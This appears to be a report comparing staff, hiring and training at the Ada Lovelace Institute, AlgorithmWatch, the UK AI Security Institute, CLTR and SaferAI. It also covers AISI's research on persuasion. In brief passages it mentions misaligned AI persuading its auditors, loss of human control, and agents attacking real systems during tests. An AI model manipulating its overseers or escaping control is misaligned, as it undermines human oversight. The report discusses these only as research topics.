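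Evaluators have made more progress on the complaint that tests leave out people. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of AISI set out five ways to assess whether an AI system influences its users, from simple checks of whether a model refuses a request to randomised trials with human participants. She argued that automated tests can detect a persuasive argument in a model's output but can't measure its effect, because that depends on the reader, the setting and how long the conversation lasts. Her team had studied nearly 100,000 participants in randomised trials.

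Access, however, still depends on the companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. During the 17 days before its access was restored, AISI had no legal power to demand the models, the weakness that the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees had described two years earlier.

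### What AISI's societal researchers study

The AI Security Institute has run two lines of research on society, which *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, calls Societal Resilience and Human Influence. The resilience team, new that year, set out to learn how businesses, public bodies and individuals use AI, and to help the government prepare for risks that appear only when many people adopt the technology. It planned to study use through usage data, interviews, case studies and field observation.

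The team chose four subjects to start with, which the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* describes:

- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as managing an energy grid;
- emotional dependence on chatbots, especially among young and vulnerable people;
- fraud and other crime;
- instability in financial markets where many AI agents trade.

The AI Security Institute also planned to monitor AI's effects on jobs, education, healthcare and justice. Its grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, supports outside researchers who work on the same questions.

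*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is an example of the resilience work. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools that let agents read data or act on other systems. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of all tool use. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't prove that an agent ran the tool. Part of the study belonged to a trial in which the UK's financial authorities tracked tools for making payments.

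The Human Influence team studies how AI systems change what people think, feel and do. Its largest experiment, run with several universities, involved more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that the most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect.

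In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The human persuaders were members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Some of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had out-persuaded them.

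| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over the comparison group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

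The design's strengths include large samples, random assignment and bonuses of up to £1,000 for the best human persuaders. But all the conversations were typed, which favours fast writers, and the participants had agreed to take part. AISI similarly noted of its earlier experiment that people outside a study may not choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot.

Both traditions have reasons to care about the results. Hackenburg and colleagues mention election campaigns, disinformation and scams, which a harms-focused organisation might study. They also mention that misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, could persuade the people who audit them. Gausen similarly told an audience of AI safety researchers that influence over humans is a step in many scenarios where people lose control of an AI system.

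### The change of name in February 2025

The original institute had a broad public purpose, but it was never a general body for AI ethics. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed risks to labour markets, public trust and international security, and noted that some were already harming people. However, it tied these present harms to advances in the most capable models.

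On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

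Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, disagreed. He accepted that national security and criminal misuse mattered, but said attention to bias had been "explicitly cut out" of AISI's scope. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report had described bias and discrimination as established harms, and asked who would now study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

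While Birtwistle objected mainly to the subjects AISI had dropped, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the New York research institute AI Now, focused on its partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate military uses of frontier AI, but warned that superficial checks could give unsafe systems official approval. She wanted evaluators to be independent of the companies whose models they test.

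Later events support part of Birtwistle's criticism. The resilience team's four starting subjects do not include bias or discrimination, and its plans do not mention the environment. The plans do cover jobs, and in February 2026 AISI published a pilot study of how AI affects productivity at work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further than Birtwistle and argues that the renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. That claim is too sweeping, because AISI built up its resilience team after the renaming and assigned it to study emotional dependence, a harm that already affects people.

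### The societal teams up to late 2026

AISI's societal work has continued under changing names. In April 2025 Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor, was its "Societal Impacts Research Director" and led the Societal Resilience team. In June 2026 AISI's public list of research areas still included Societal Resilience and Human Influence. That same month, AISI advertised for a research engineer to join a "Societal Impacts" team that studied crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

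By July, the AI Security Institute's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advertisement described the Societal Impacts team more narrowly, as studying how AI can influence "what people believe, decide, and do". This closely resembles the earlier description of the Human Influence team. AISI may have merged the two teams, or it may have used Societal Impacts as the name for both, as Summerfield's title suggests. Job advertisements aren't enough to tell which, and AISI does not seem to have announced a merger.

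There is mixed evidence from the autumn on whether the AI Security Institute's (AISI) societal work shrank. In October its job board carried eight listings, including one for an engineering lead in Human Influence and none under Societal Resilience or Societal Impacts. None of the 18 posts on AISI's blog from 18 June to 26 October has a title about how AI affects its users or society, and most concern cyber-attacks, biology or the behaviour of AI agents. But the blog covers only what AISI chooses to publicise there. It has no post about the 2026 persuasion study, for example, so the lack of such titles is weak evidence that the work shrank.

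Oliver Ilott, the founding director of the UK AI Security Institute, moved to a senior AI post in the science ministry in 2025. His interim replacement was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as a sign that the focus on national security would last.

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* names his successor as Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute. Nate Burnikell, previously deputy director of its research unit, became chief strategy officer. As AISI's directors, both signed a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. Ilott went on to lead the government's new AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director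 general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

The published careers of these four men and of Konstantin Sietzy include no job at a harms-focused organisation. Sietzy's part of AISI's research unit evaluates frontier models and develops ways to reduce their societal impacts. AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy* says he spent nearly a decade at the consultancy McKinsey, working on health security and pandemic preparedness. De Zoete's arrival shows that AISI has not become a permanent posting for intelligence officials.

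### Common ground or a security agenda

AISI can be seen as a place where people from both traditions can work on the same problems. The persuasion research supports this view, since the same experiment can inform both a campaigner against disinformation and a researcher worried about losing control of AI. AISI also offers resources and salaries that a charity would struggle to match. Its societal researchers get access to unreleased models and the money to run trials with thousands of participants, and most offers for the research engineer's post fall between £65,000 and £145,000.

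The other view is that AISI draws researchers away from present harms and into work limited by the security agenda. AISI's own criteria for choosing research support this view, since they give priority to severe and widespread harms, threats to national security, and risks that the most advanced models make worse. A simple statistical program that wrongly denies people benefits could hurt many families and still not meet the last criterion. A researcher who had studied such programs would probably have to change subject to work at AISI, whereas a specialist in emotional dependence on chatbots would not.

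The resilience team's recruitment also suggests a focus on security. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, to work on technical protections for models that anyone can download. This work is useful against harms such as AI-generated abuse images, but it needs a machine learning specialist more than somebody trained in rights or social policy. The strategy and delivery post of July 2026 was open to a much wider range of backgrounds. It paid between £44,620 and £52,090 and, according to the advertisement, did not involve doing research.

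Researchers who moved to AISI would also lose some independence. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Its staff are subject to the Civil Service Code, so they could hardly criticise the government in public as Birtwistle did in 2025. However, they could present evidence directly to ministers and developers, which some researchers may reasonably value more than a press statement.

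The security reading explains AISI's priorities and choice of leaders better than the common-ground reading does. The common-ground reading fits the research on persuasion and emotional dependence, but it does not extend to bias and discrimination, which are central to the harms-focused tradition. The known cases are too few and too poorly documented to show whether AISI draws harms researchers into new subjects. Jones, for example, had worked on online disinformation at Demos, so a post studying AI persuasion would return him to familiar questions, while a post testing models for cyber-attacks would be a change of field.

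## Whom the Ada Lovelace Institute and AlgorithmWatch hire and what juniors learn there

Strait and Jones look like exceptions among people who have worked at harms-focused organisations. None of 29 staff biographies online in early December 2026 lists a frontier-risk organisation as an earlier or later employer. Twenty are of past and present policy and research staff at the Ada Lovelace Institute, and nine are of people in policy, research and campaigns at AlgorithmWatch. The closest link is Jones's summer fellowship at GovAI.

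These biographies do not cover everyone. The nine from AlgorithmWatch, for example, cover only a small part of its staff and leave out people who work in operations, fundraising or software. Some biographies are also old. MyData's *Aidan Peppin* comes from a 2020 conference.

### Where the staff came from

The table groups people by the type of employer they had before joining.

| Previous employer | Ada Lovelace Institute | AlgorithmWatch |
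|---|---|---|
| Government | 4 | 0 |
| Charities, think tanks and consumer or rights groups | 5 | 2 |
| Consultancy and public affairs | 2 | 0 |
| Technology companies | 2 | 1 |
| Journalism | 0 | 1 |
| Frontier-risk organisations | 0 | 0 |
| Several types in no clear order, or none named | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 9 |

Two of the four who came to the Ada Lovelace Institute from government had worked at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised ministers on data and AI. Michael Birtwistle led the centre's work on regulation, according to IAPP's profile *Michael Birtwistle*. Mahi Hardalupas was a policy adviser there, whose subjects included foundation models. The third, Nuala Polo, led the science ministry's work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems do what their makers claim, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *Nuala Polo*. The fourth, the institute's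 director Gaia Marcus, came from a data unit in the ministry for housing and local government, according to IGC's *Gaia Marcus*.

The charities and think tanks are Demos, the innovation charity Nesta, the health foundation Wellcome, the consumer group Which? and the Open Data Institute. Matt Davies, who had earlier advised members of Labour's shadow cabinet, joined from the Open Data Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since moved Davies from UK public policy to economic and social policy. The seven with no clear previous employer include a human rights lawyer, a research assistant who had just finished a master's degree in AI, and Julia Smakman, for whom the Tech Policy Press page *Julia Smakman* lists two law degrees but no earlier job.

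AlgorithmWatch hires more people from journalism and human rights work. John Albert was a visual journalist and documentary producer before he covered platform regulation, according to AlgorithmWatch CH's *John Albert (he/him)*. Sarah Michot, a junior policy and campaigning manager, had worked at Human Rights Watch and the German Institute for Human Rights. AlgorithmWatch's *More Algorithms, more Watchers* mentions her and a colleague who used to build machine learning systems for online retailers.

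The zero for government in AlgorithmWatch's column is slightly misleading. Four of the nine had worked for a government or the European Commission, but their biographies list several employers without a clear order. One is Oliver Marsh, head of tech research. Tech Policy Press' *Oliver Marsh* lists Downing Street official and online harms analyst at Demos among his previous jobs. Jones worked at Demos too, on disinformation, so the London think tank's social media research helped to staff both harms-focused organisations.

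Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, AlgorithmWatch's head of policy, came from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the Berlin think tank now called interface, which is neither an AI ethics nor a frontier-risk organisation. AlgorithmWatch's *Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann (he/him)* describes his work there as digital rights and surveillance, so the move kept him within the AI ethics tradition.

How much does the row of zeros prove? Seventeen of the 29 biographies give a clear type of previous employer. Suppose that one recruit in ten really came from a frontier-risk organisation, and that these 17 were a random sample of recruits. The chance of finding none would be:

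0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17

That is about one time in six. Judging by the biographies, frontier-risk organisations are therefore unlikely to be a major source of recruits, but they could be a minor one. Several people also mention earlier work for unnamed think tanks.

The evidence on departures is weaker still. The institute's web pages about Strait and Jones still describe them as current staff, although both went to AISI. Its pages about other former employees use the past tense but omit where they went next. Later employers sometimes provide this information. LSE's *Christopher Thomas* lists a former Ada Lovelace Institute researcher's jobs there, at the Oxford Internet Institute and at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It gives no dates, so it shows a career in data ethics and regulation but not the order of the jobs.

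Junior researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute have regular reason to consider leaving. The researcher posts that the institute advertised in June 2023, August 2025 and November 2025 all carried two-year fixed-term contracts. The November 2025 advertisement, Ada Lovelace Institute's *Researcher* (2025), offered a salary from £41,767. A junior on such a contract must win a renewal or find other work within two years, and could move to a frontier-risk organisation at that point. The public record shows how often these contracts end much more clearly than it shows where people go next.

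### What a junior learns at the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* treats AI systems as "sociotechnical", meaning that the systems and the settings in which people use them influence each other. A tool that reads X-rays accurately in a laboratory may still do badly in a hospital if radiologists ignore its warnings or it doubles their paperwork. Testing the software alone would miss both problems. Juniors therefore spend much of their training learning how to study what happens where people use a system.

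The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Job description* (2025) for a policy researcher includes analysing legislation, white papers, academic studies and official data, and writing submissions to consultations, in which a government asks for comments on a proposal. A useful submission has to identify which provision would cause a problem and suggest what should replace it. The researcher also follows parliamentary debates, supports interviews and public deliberation, develops recommendations and makes sure that factual statements are accurate. Candidates need experience of policy research or legal analysis, while experience with committees or working groups is desirable but not required.

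The participation team teaches different skills. Its researchers work with people whom AI affects. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Job description* (2025), for a post created that November, covers designing studies, doing fieldwork, analysing the results and writing them up. The postholder must also help improve ethical procedures and take part in "reflexive practice", in which researchers examine how their own position affects what they ask and conclude. Experience of running a citizens' jury or something similar is an advantage. In a citizens' jury, a small group from the public hears from specialists, questions them and discusses the subject at length before making recommendations.

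The institute also uses surveys, and in one of them 72% of the UK public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *News & events*. The survey was nationally representative, so the figure is good evidence of how common the view is, but it doesn't show which laws people had in mind or what they would give up to get them. A jury can explore those questions, though a couple of dozen jurors are too few to represent the country.

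*Measuring Up*, which the institute published in May 2026, is a recent example of a project that ended in a recommendation. It found that the British government mostly can't tell whether its oversight of AI in public services works, as Horton (2026) reports in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*. Policymakers had concentrated on producing principles, frameworks and voluntary commitments, and the government still lacked ways to measure whether its oversight was working. The institute recommended evaluating AI governance far more rigorously, and warned that public services might otherwise adopt AI faster than anyone could assess it.

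Such measurement is difficult. Suppose a ministry requires every department to publish a record of each algorithm it uses. Counting the records shows whether departments obeyed, but not whether anybody has ever used a record to challenge a wrong decision, which was the point of publishing them. Finding that out takes the skills listed in the two job descriptions, because a researcher would need to interview claimants and their advisers, read appeal decisions, and ask officials what they changed as a result.

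The Ada Lovelace Institute says it needs more than good findings to have influence. It looks for effects in five areas: law and policy, the practice of companies and public bodies, awareness of a problem, attitudes, and people's capacity to act. Junior researchers help write case studies of these effects and work with the communications team on how to present results. Someone who stays for two years should learn how a minister's office or a regulator uses research, which most doctoral students never do.

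The Ada Lovelace Institute's training has become more specialised. In June 2023 the institute advertised for a researcher to give "generalist research support" (*Job description*, 2023). In August 2026 it had two research assistant posts open, with quite different requirements. One, *Research Assistant (Social and Economic Policy & Public Participation and Research Practice)*, called for social or economic research skills and some experience of interviews or workshops. Its duties included supporting the Community Forum, an advisory panel that gives particular weight to people from underrepresented communities, and studying how the government deals with large technology companies.

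The other post is closer to what frontier-risk organisations do. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Research Assistant (Emerging Technology and Industry Practice)* required strong skills in data science, machine learning or computational social science. The assistant would improve the metrics and methods for evaluating AI systems in real use, and run case studies of how those systems perform. The job sits in the programme that Strait used to lead. The institute's 2025 job advertisement, *Associate Director, Emerging Technology and Industry Practice*, gave the team's size as four to eight researchers, so only a few people get this training at any one time.

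### What a junior learns at AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch combines research with campaigning. Marsh's job includes fitting its research strategy to its advocacy. Staff may work on an investigation, a legal complaint and a public campaign about the same system.

Platforms do not publish what their algorithms show to each user, so investigators can use data donation, in which volunteers share a record of what they saw. Researchers can then compare, for instance, what a platform recommended to people of different ages who had watched the same video. AlgorithmWatch's DataSkop project used this method, and *Welcome to our DataSkop team* lists a product manager with web development experience and a software developer among its staff. Volunteers are not a random sample of users, so donated data is better for proving that something happens than for measuring how often. Handling the data teaches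 staff about consent, privacy and how companies can obstruct outside research.

AlgorithmWatch took two concerns to a regulator about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above ordinary search results. The answers may be wrong, and people who read only the summary do not visit the websites that supplied the information, which could eventually damage the organisations that produce reliable material.

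In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch joined an alliance of media and digital organisations that complained about Google AI Overviews to the Bundesnetzagentur (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). The agency enforces the EU's Digital Services Act in Germany, which sets duties for online platforms and search engines. The alliance included the German Journalists' Association, two newspaper publishers' associations and Corint Media, which manages publishers' rights. According to heise online's *AI summaries*, Corint Media argues that the technology is opaque and spreads false or invented content, contrary to the aims of the Act.

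The legal argument depends on the Act's requirement that very large platforms and search engines assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to freedom of expression. A single false summary would not normally amount to a systemic risk, but a design that steers millions of readers away from news sites might. Whoever drafts such a complaint has to connect individual examples to the design of the service, and that design to a harm the law recognises.

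The complainants also had to agree with one another. Publishers lose advertising income when readers stay on Google's page, while a non-profit like AlgorithmWatch cares about the quality of public information. They could support the same complaint for different reasons, and Stix and Maas had proposed that the two AI traditions cooperate in a similar way.

The Bundesnetzagentur had limited power to act because Google has its European headquarters in Ireland and the European Commission supervises the systemic-risk duties of the largest services. A German complaint is therefore mainly a way to start proceedings elsewhere. It also had to compete with many others for the agency's attention. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) received more than 2,000 complaints through its portal in 2025, most of them about poorly explained decisions to restrict accounts or remove content, and about awkward systems for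 reporting illegal material.

No decision on the alliance's complaint seems to be public. Germany's media regulators, a separate set of authorities, later ruled against both Google and the AI search company Perplexity. According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, they reasoned that the Digital Services Act protects companies from liability for material that other people supply, but not for AI-generated answers, which are new content. The regulators also accused Google of using its summaries to make links to journalism less prominent.

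That was close to what the alliance had complained about, but the complaint didn't necessarily cause the ruling. The regulators had their own powers, and publishers had been protesting loudly for months. A German court also added to the pressure. heise online's *AI Overviews* reports a Frankfurt decision that false AI statements about a company can count as anti-competitive obstruction. AlgorithmWatch can fairly claim only to have raised the issue early.

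AlgorithmWatch's staff also advise the authorities they lobby. From 2024 to 2026, its co-founder and executive director, Matthias Spielkamp, sat on the advisory council to the office that received the complaint, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders*. Angela Müller, who runs the Swiss organisation, belongs to expert groups within the Swiss federal administration. Juniors can therefore see both public campaigning and advisory work.

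### The AlgorithmWatch reporting fellowship

AlgorithmWatch trains people outside its own staff through its Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship, which has supported 34 journalists and researchers since 2023. The fellowship lasts about six months and includes mentoring, editorial help and monthly meetings. In its call for the 2025–26 round, AlgorithmWatch offered each fellow €7,400 before tax, paid against invoices, without an employment contract or office space. Fellows must produce at least one piece of work, such as an article or a report, which they may publish anywhere. They do no advocacy, which AlgorithmWatch keeps separate from reporting.

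AlgorithmWatch (2025) announced eight fellows from about 150 applicants, roughly one in 19, for the round that began in late 2025. The fellows' projects cover face recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, sensitive information in chatbots and AI-generated intimate images.

Thirty fellows have public biographies, and 21 of them are journalists. The rest include a human rights lawyer, several doctoral students and a software engineer with 20 years' experience. The engineer, Nathan Schepers, and the reporter Michael Bird reported on working conditions in the supply chain of companies that train AI. Schepers was also a researcher and technical consultant on the project. None of the 30 biographies mentions a job at a frontier-risk organisation.

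Judging by its call for applications, the AlgorithmWatch fellowship teaches fellows to report on real cases. Applicants need no background in computer science. They should propose stories with a narrative and "practical, real-life cases", and AlgorithmWatch turns down theoretical or academic research. This is sensible for reporters, who need people and documents to make a story, but it leaves little room for a fellow who wants to write about a possible future catastrophe.

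The call did mention frontier risk, but as something to investigate. One suggested topic was how lobbyists and decision-makers who champion longtermism and effective altruism, the two movements closest to frontier-risk funding, affect politics in Europe. An opportunities board on the Effective Altruism website advertised the same fellowship. Its entry, *Reporting Fellowship*, listed it under "AI safety & policy" and recommended it for building skills and testing whether a career suited the reader. There's no sign that anyone applied as a result, but somebody in the effective altruism community thought that training at a harms-focused organisation could be useful to its members.

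### Skills that carry over and gaps to fill

A policy researcher leaving either organisation would have many skills that a frontier-risk employer could use. Reading draft legislation, answering consultations and briefing officials are much the same tasks whether the subject is welfare algorithms or biological weapons. Experience with EU law is especially useful. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the AI Act uses the same term and imposes a similar duty on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. The risks differ, but someone who has argued over a platform's risk assessment will be able to recognise a weak one from an AI company.

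Senior policy staff would find it easiest to move to frontier-risk organisations, because any organisation that wants to influence European rules on frontier models needs their skills. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Job description* (2025) for its head of EU and global AI governance required expert knowledge of the AI Act, familiarity with EU institutions and experience planning how to influence policy.

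A technical background isn't always necessary. GovAI's *John Lidiard* describes a research scholar with a degree in English and a master's in international security. He had been a senior policy adviser on digital technology in the UK government and had supported the delivery of AISI's misuse evaluations. Rebecca Anselmetti, the AISI research strategy manager who came from the science ministry, has studied AI's effects on society and had worked on the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Rebecca Anselmetti*. Polo came to the Ada Lovelace Institute from the same ministry. Whitehall may therefore be a source of staff for both traditions, even if few people move directly between them.

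Research posts are harder to get. AISI asked for programming or machine learning skills in its advertisements for researchers, even for its work on society. Its chief scientist, Irving, recounts in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined, and he encourages other technical people to join too. A lawyer or an interviewer from the Ada Lovelace Institute could not compete for these jobs without retraining, but the research assistant the institute sought in August 2026 might be able to after a few years.

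The two harms-focused organisations also don't train their juniors in security, which Lidiard had studied. Much frontier-risk work concerns subjects such as cyber-attacks and pathogens, so a junior who moved into it would have to learn enough to judge whether a model's answer about a virus is dangerous or merely alarming, or know which specialist to ask.

The least obvious gap is in how to handle evidence. If a benefits office's software wrongly flags foreigners for fraud, an AlgorithmWatch investigator can interview the people affected, request documents and compare error rates between groups. Researchers studying whether a new model would help a novice make a pathogen have no victims to interview. They have to build substitute tasks, compare people who use the model with people who don't, and then argue about how far the results apply to a real attacker. A person trained to distrust claims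 without documented cases may find that argument uncomfortable, but may also be good at spotting when it has very little evidence behind it.

These gaps are inferences from job advertisements and a few biographies, and employers often hire people who don't meet every advertised requirement. The list still suggests that the obstacles differ by type of job. An AlgorithmWatch campaigner could probably move into frontier-risk communications or policy fairly quickly, but would have to start again near the bottom in model evaluation.

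### How both organisations treat the most capable models

Both organisations pay some attention to frontier AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute has worked on it more directly, and its staff can study how to govern general-purpose models without leaving. Connor Dunlop's research there covered these models from assessment before they reach the market to monitoring after release, according to the OECD's *Connor Dunlop*. His publications at the institute include pieces on post-deployment monitoring and safety infrastructure for European AI. Harry Farmer's biography at the institute lists *Delegation Nation*, a February 2025 briefing on advanced AI assistants. The institute also responded to a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which SaferAI also worked on.

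Its strategy keeps some distance from the frontier-risk tradition, however. In her introduction, dated September 2025, Marcus describes people who see AI as an existential threat "with all current harms overshadowed by potential future peril". Others, she writes, see it as an ever-present companion, and others still as a trivial novelty or a source of harm to the vulnerable. She concludes that each view will prove incomplete. She adds that experts disagree about whether artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work, is achievable. But she takes seriously the possibility of unprecedented acceleration in AI capabilities, "whether in the next years or the next decades".

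The strategy's introduction quickly became dated in describing AI systems as "positioned as being on the verge of" acting as autonomous agents. By late 2026 agents were carrying out long tasks by themselves, and some had attacked real computer systems during AISI's tests. The strategy does include a commitment to help policymakers prepare for advanced assistants, agents and disruption to the labour market. It is less clear whether that work covers agents escaping human control, since the August 2026 research assistant post concerned risks from the "downstream application" of AI, meaning what happens once organisations put a system to use.

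Individual staff can go further in their own research. Davies is also a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, studying "gradual disempowerment". LSE's *Matt Davies* page describes this as the fear that widespread use of AI could weaken the link between human interests and large systems such as markets and democratic institutions. AI safety researchers discuss the same possibility, often as a way catastrophe could happen without a single dramatic event. Davies studies it through political philosophy, including Marxism and critical theory, and did not have to leave a harms-focused organisation to do so.

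AlgorithmWatch studies capable models through the products people use. Its *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship Stories* includes investigations of how popular chatbots recommend anti-abortion websites to pregnant people, and of the slow regulation of AI-generated child abuse images. These systems may be among the most powerful on the market, but the investigators study what they have already done to people. Fellows have also examined data centres and the working conditions of people who prepare training data. AlgorithmWatch has no obvious place for a researcher who wants to test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

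The institute's wider remit could encourage researchers who become interested in frontier models to stay, but it also gives them the knowledge and contacts to leave. The only two people documented as moving to the frontier-risk side had worked on the institute's study of model evaluations. AlgorithmWatch does less work on frontier models, so a junior there with the same interest would have a stronger reason to leave but less relevant experience to show a new employer.

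## Whom the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI hire and what juniors learn there

Biographies from the frontier-risk side show the same gap. In early December 2026, biographies were online for eight people who work or have worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and five who work or have worked at SaferAI. None of the thirteen is known to have come straight from a harms-focused organisation, but three had previously worked on disinformation, social policy or fairness, at a ministry, the OECD and a university.

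### Previous employers

The table counts the last employer that each person is known to have had before joining or founding the organisation.

| Previous employer | CLTR | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and international bodies | 3 | 1 |
| Universities | 2 | 1 |
| Frontier-risk research, its funders and effective altruism groups | 3 | 1 |
| Harms-focused organisations | 0 | 0 |
| Several types in no clear order, or none named | 0 | 2 |
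| Total | 8 | 5 |

Both of CLTR's founders came from government. Angus Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, and Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That background suits a think tank that mainly advises ministers and officials.

Three recruits came from universities. Jess Whittlestone joined CLTR from Cambridge. Sophie Rose, a biosecurity adviser at CLTR, had been a research fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sophie Rose*. Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's managing director, did technical research on language models at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to the OECD's *Henry Papadatos*.

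Four people came to CLTR and SaferAI from organisations with a similar subject or outlook. Gabriella Overödder, whom CLTR hired at the same time as Whittlestone, had run Effective Altruism Sweden. Richard Moulange had been a summer fellow at GovAI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Richard Moulange*. Hamish Hobbs is CLTR's director of AI policy, according to GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs*. He previously worked for Longview, a philanthropic organisation that placed him at the OECD to study how governments could manage long-term, extreme risks. Malcolm Murray joined SaferAI in September 2024 after a year as a GovAI research affiliate, according to The Org's *Malcolm Murray*.

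The table sorts people by their last employer, which hides much of their earlier experience. Murray had spent eight years at Gartner, a business research company, where he oversaw work on risk and audit. That experience is closer to his job at SaferAI than the label "frontier-risk research" suggests. Hobbs had earlier advised the UK government's Office for AI and the Australian prime minister's department, according to Longview's *Hamish Hobbs*. If the table used each person's longest job instead, the first row would probably grow and the third would shrink.

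Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, is in the last row because his biographies do not show which of his earlier activities was most recent. The Foresight Institute says that EffiSciences, the French group he co-founded, trained hundreds of French students in AI safety, so "responsible AI" in his OECD profile does not indicate a background in AI ethics. Campos also worked for a year at a language-model start-up. The row also includes James Gealy, who leads SaferAI's standards work and whose profile lists no earlier employer.

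Nine people were hired, as opposed to founding the organisation, and have a clear previous employer. Nine is a small sample. If 28% of all recruits really came from harms-focused organisations, a random nine would still include none of them about one time in twenty:

0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05

The biographies therefore make it unlikely that a third or more of recruits come from harms-focused organisations, but they can't rule out one in ten. The nine are also not a random sample. CLTR's older *Our Team* page lists eleven staff, five of whom are missing from the count.

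The biographies show almost nothing about departures, because nearly all of them date from before or during the job. A footnote in SaferAI's study of company safety frameworks says that its first author, Lily Stelling, did the work "while at SaferAI". This implies that she had left by publication, but the paper gives no new employer.

The best-documented move away from frontier-risk work is Elizabeth Seger's. GovAI's own entry left her route from there to the Tony Blair Institute unclear, but according to the Institute's *Elizabeth Seger*, she was director of digital policy at Demos in between. At Demos she co-founded a network that coordinates civil society's responses to AI-related threats to public information. Demos fits neither the AI ethics nor the frontier-risk label, so this is at most an indirect move between the two fields. Demos also appears in the careers of Elliot Jones and Oliver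 Marsh, but only Seger arrived from the frontier-risk side.

### Experience of present harms

Whether Tommy Shaffer Shane's move to CLTR counts as a move from AI ethics to frontier risk depends on how those fields are defined. Before CLTR he worked for the UK government, where he led the building of a £10 million platform that used AI to analyse online disinformation. Before that he was head of policy at First Draft, a non-profit that countered disinformation, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Tommy Shaffer Shane*.

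First Draft's main subject was false information, whether or not AI had produced or spread it, so it falls outside a strict definition of a harms-focused organisation. Under a looser definition it would count, and Shaffer Shane would have moved indirectly, through government, much as Jones and Andrew Strait did. His subject had begun to change before he joined CLTR. At the science ministry he also assessed "epistemic risks from frontier AI" (threats to people's ability to work out what is true), according to CNAS's *Tommy Shaffer Shane*.

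Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's head of policy, had less background in AI. The OECD's *Chloé Touzet* describes her earlier job as policy research in its directorate for employment, labour and social affairs. She spent five years at the OECD, according to RUSI's *Chloe Touzet*. Her doctorate examined why governments use particular tax instruments to help people on low incomes. Work and inequality are also central concerns of the Ada Lovelace Institute, but published accounts of her career don't show that she studied how AI affects them.

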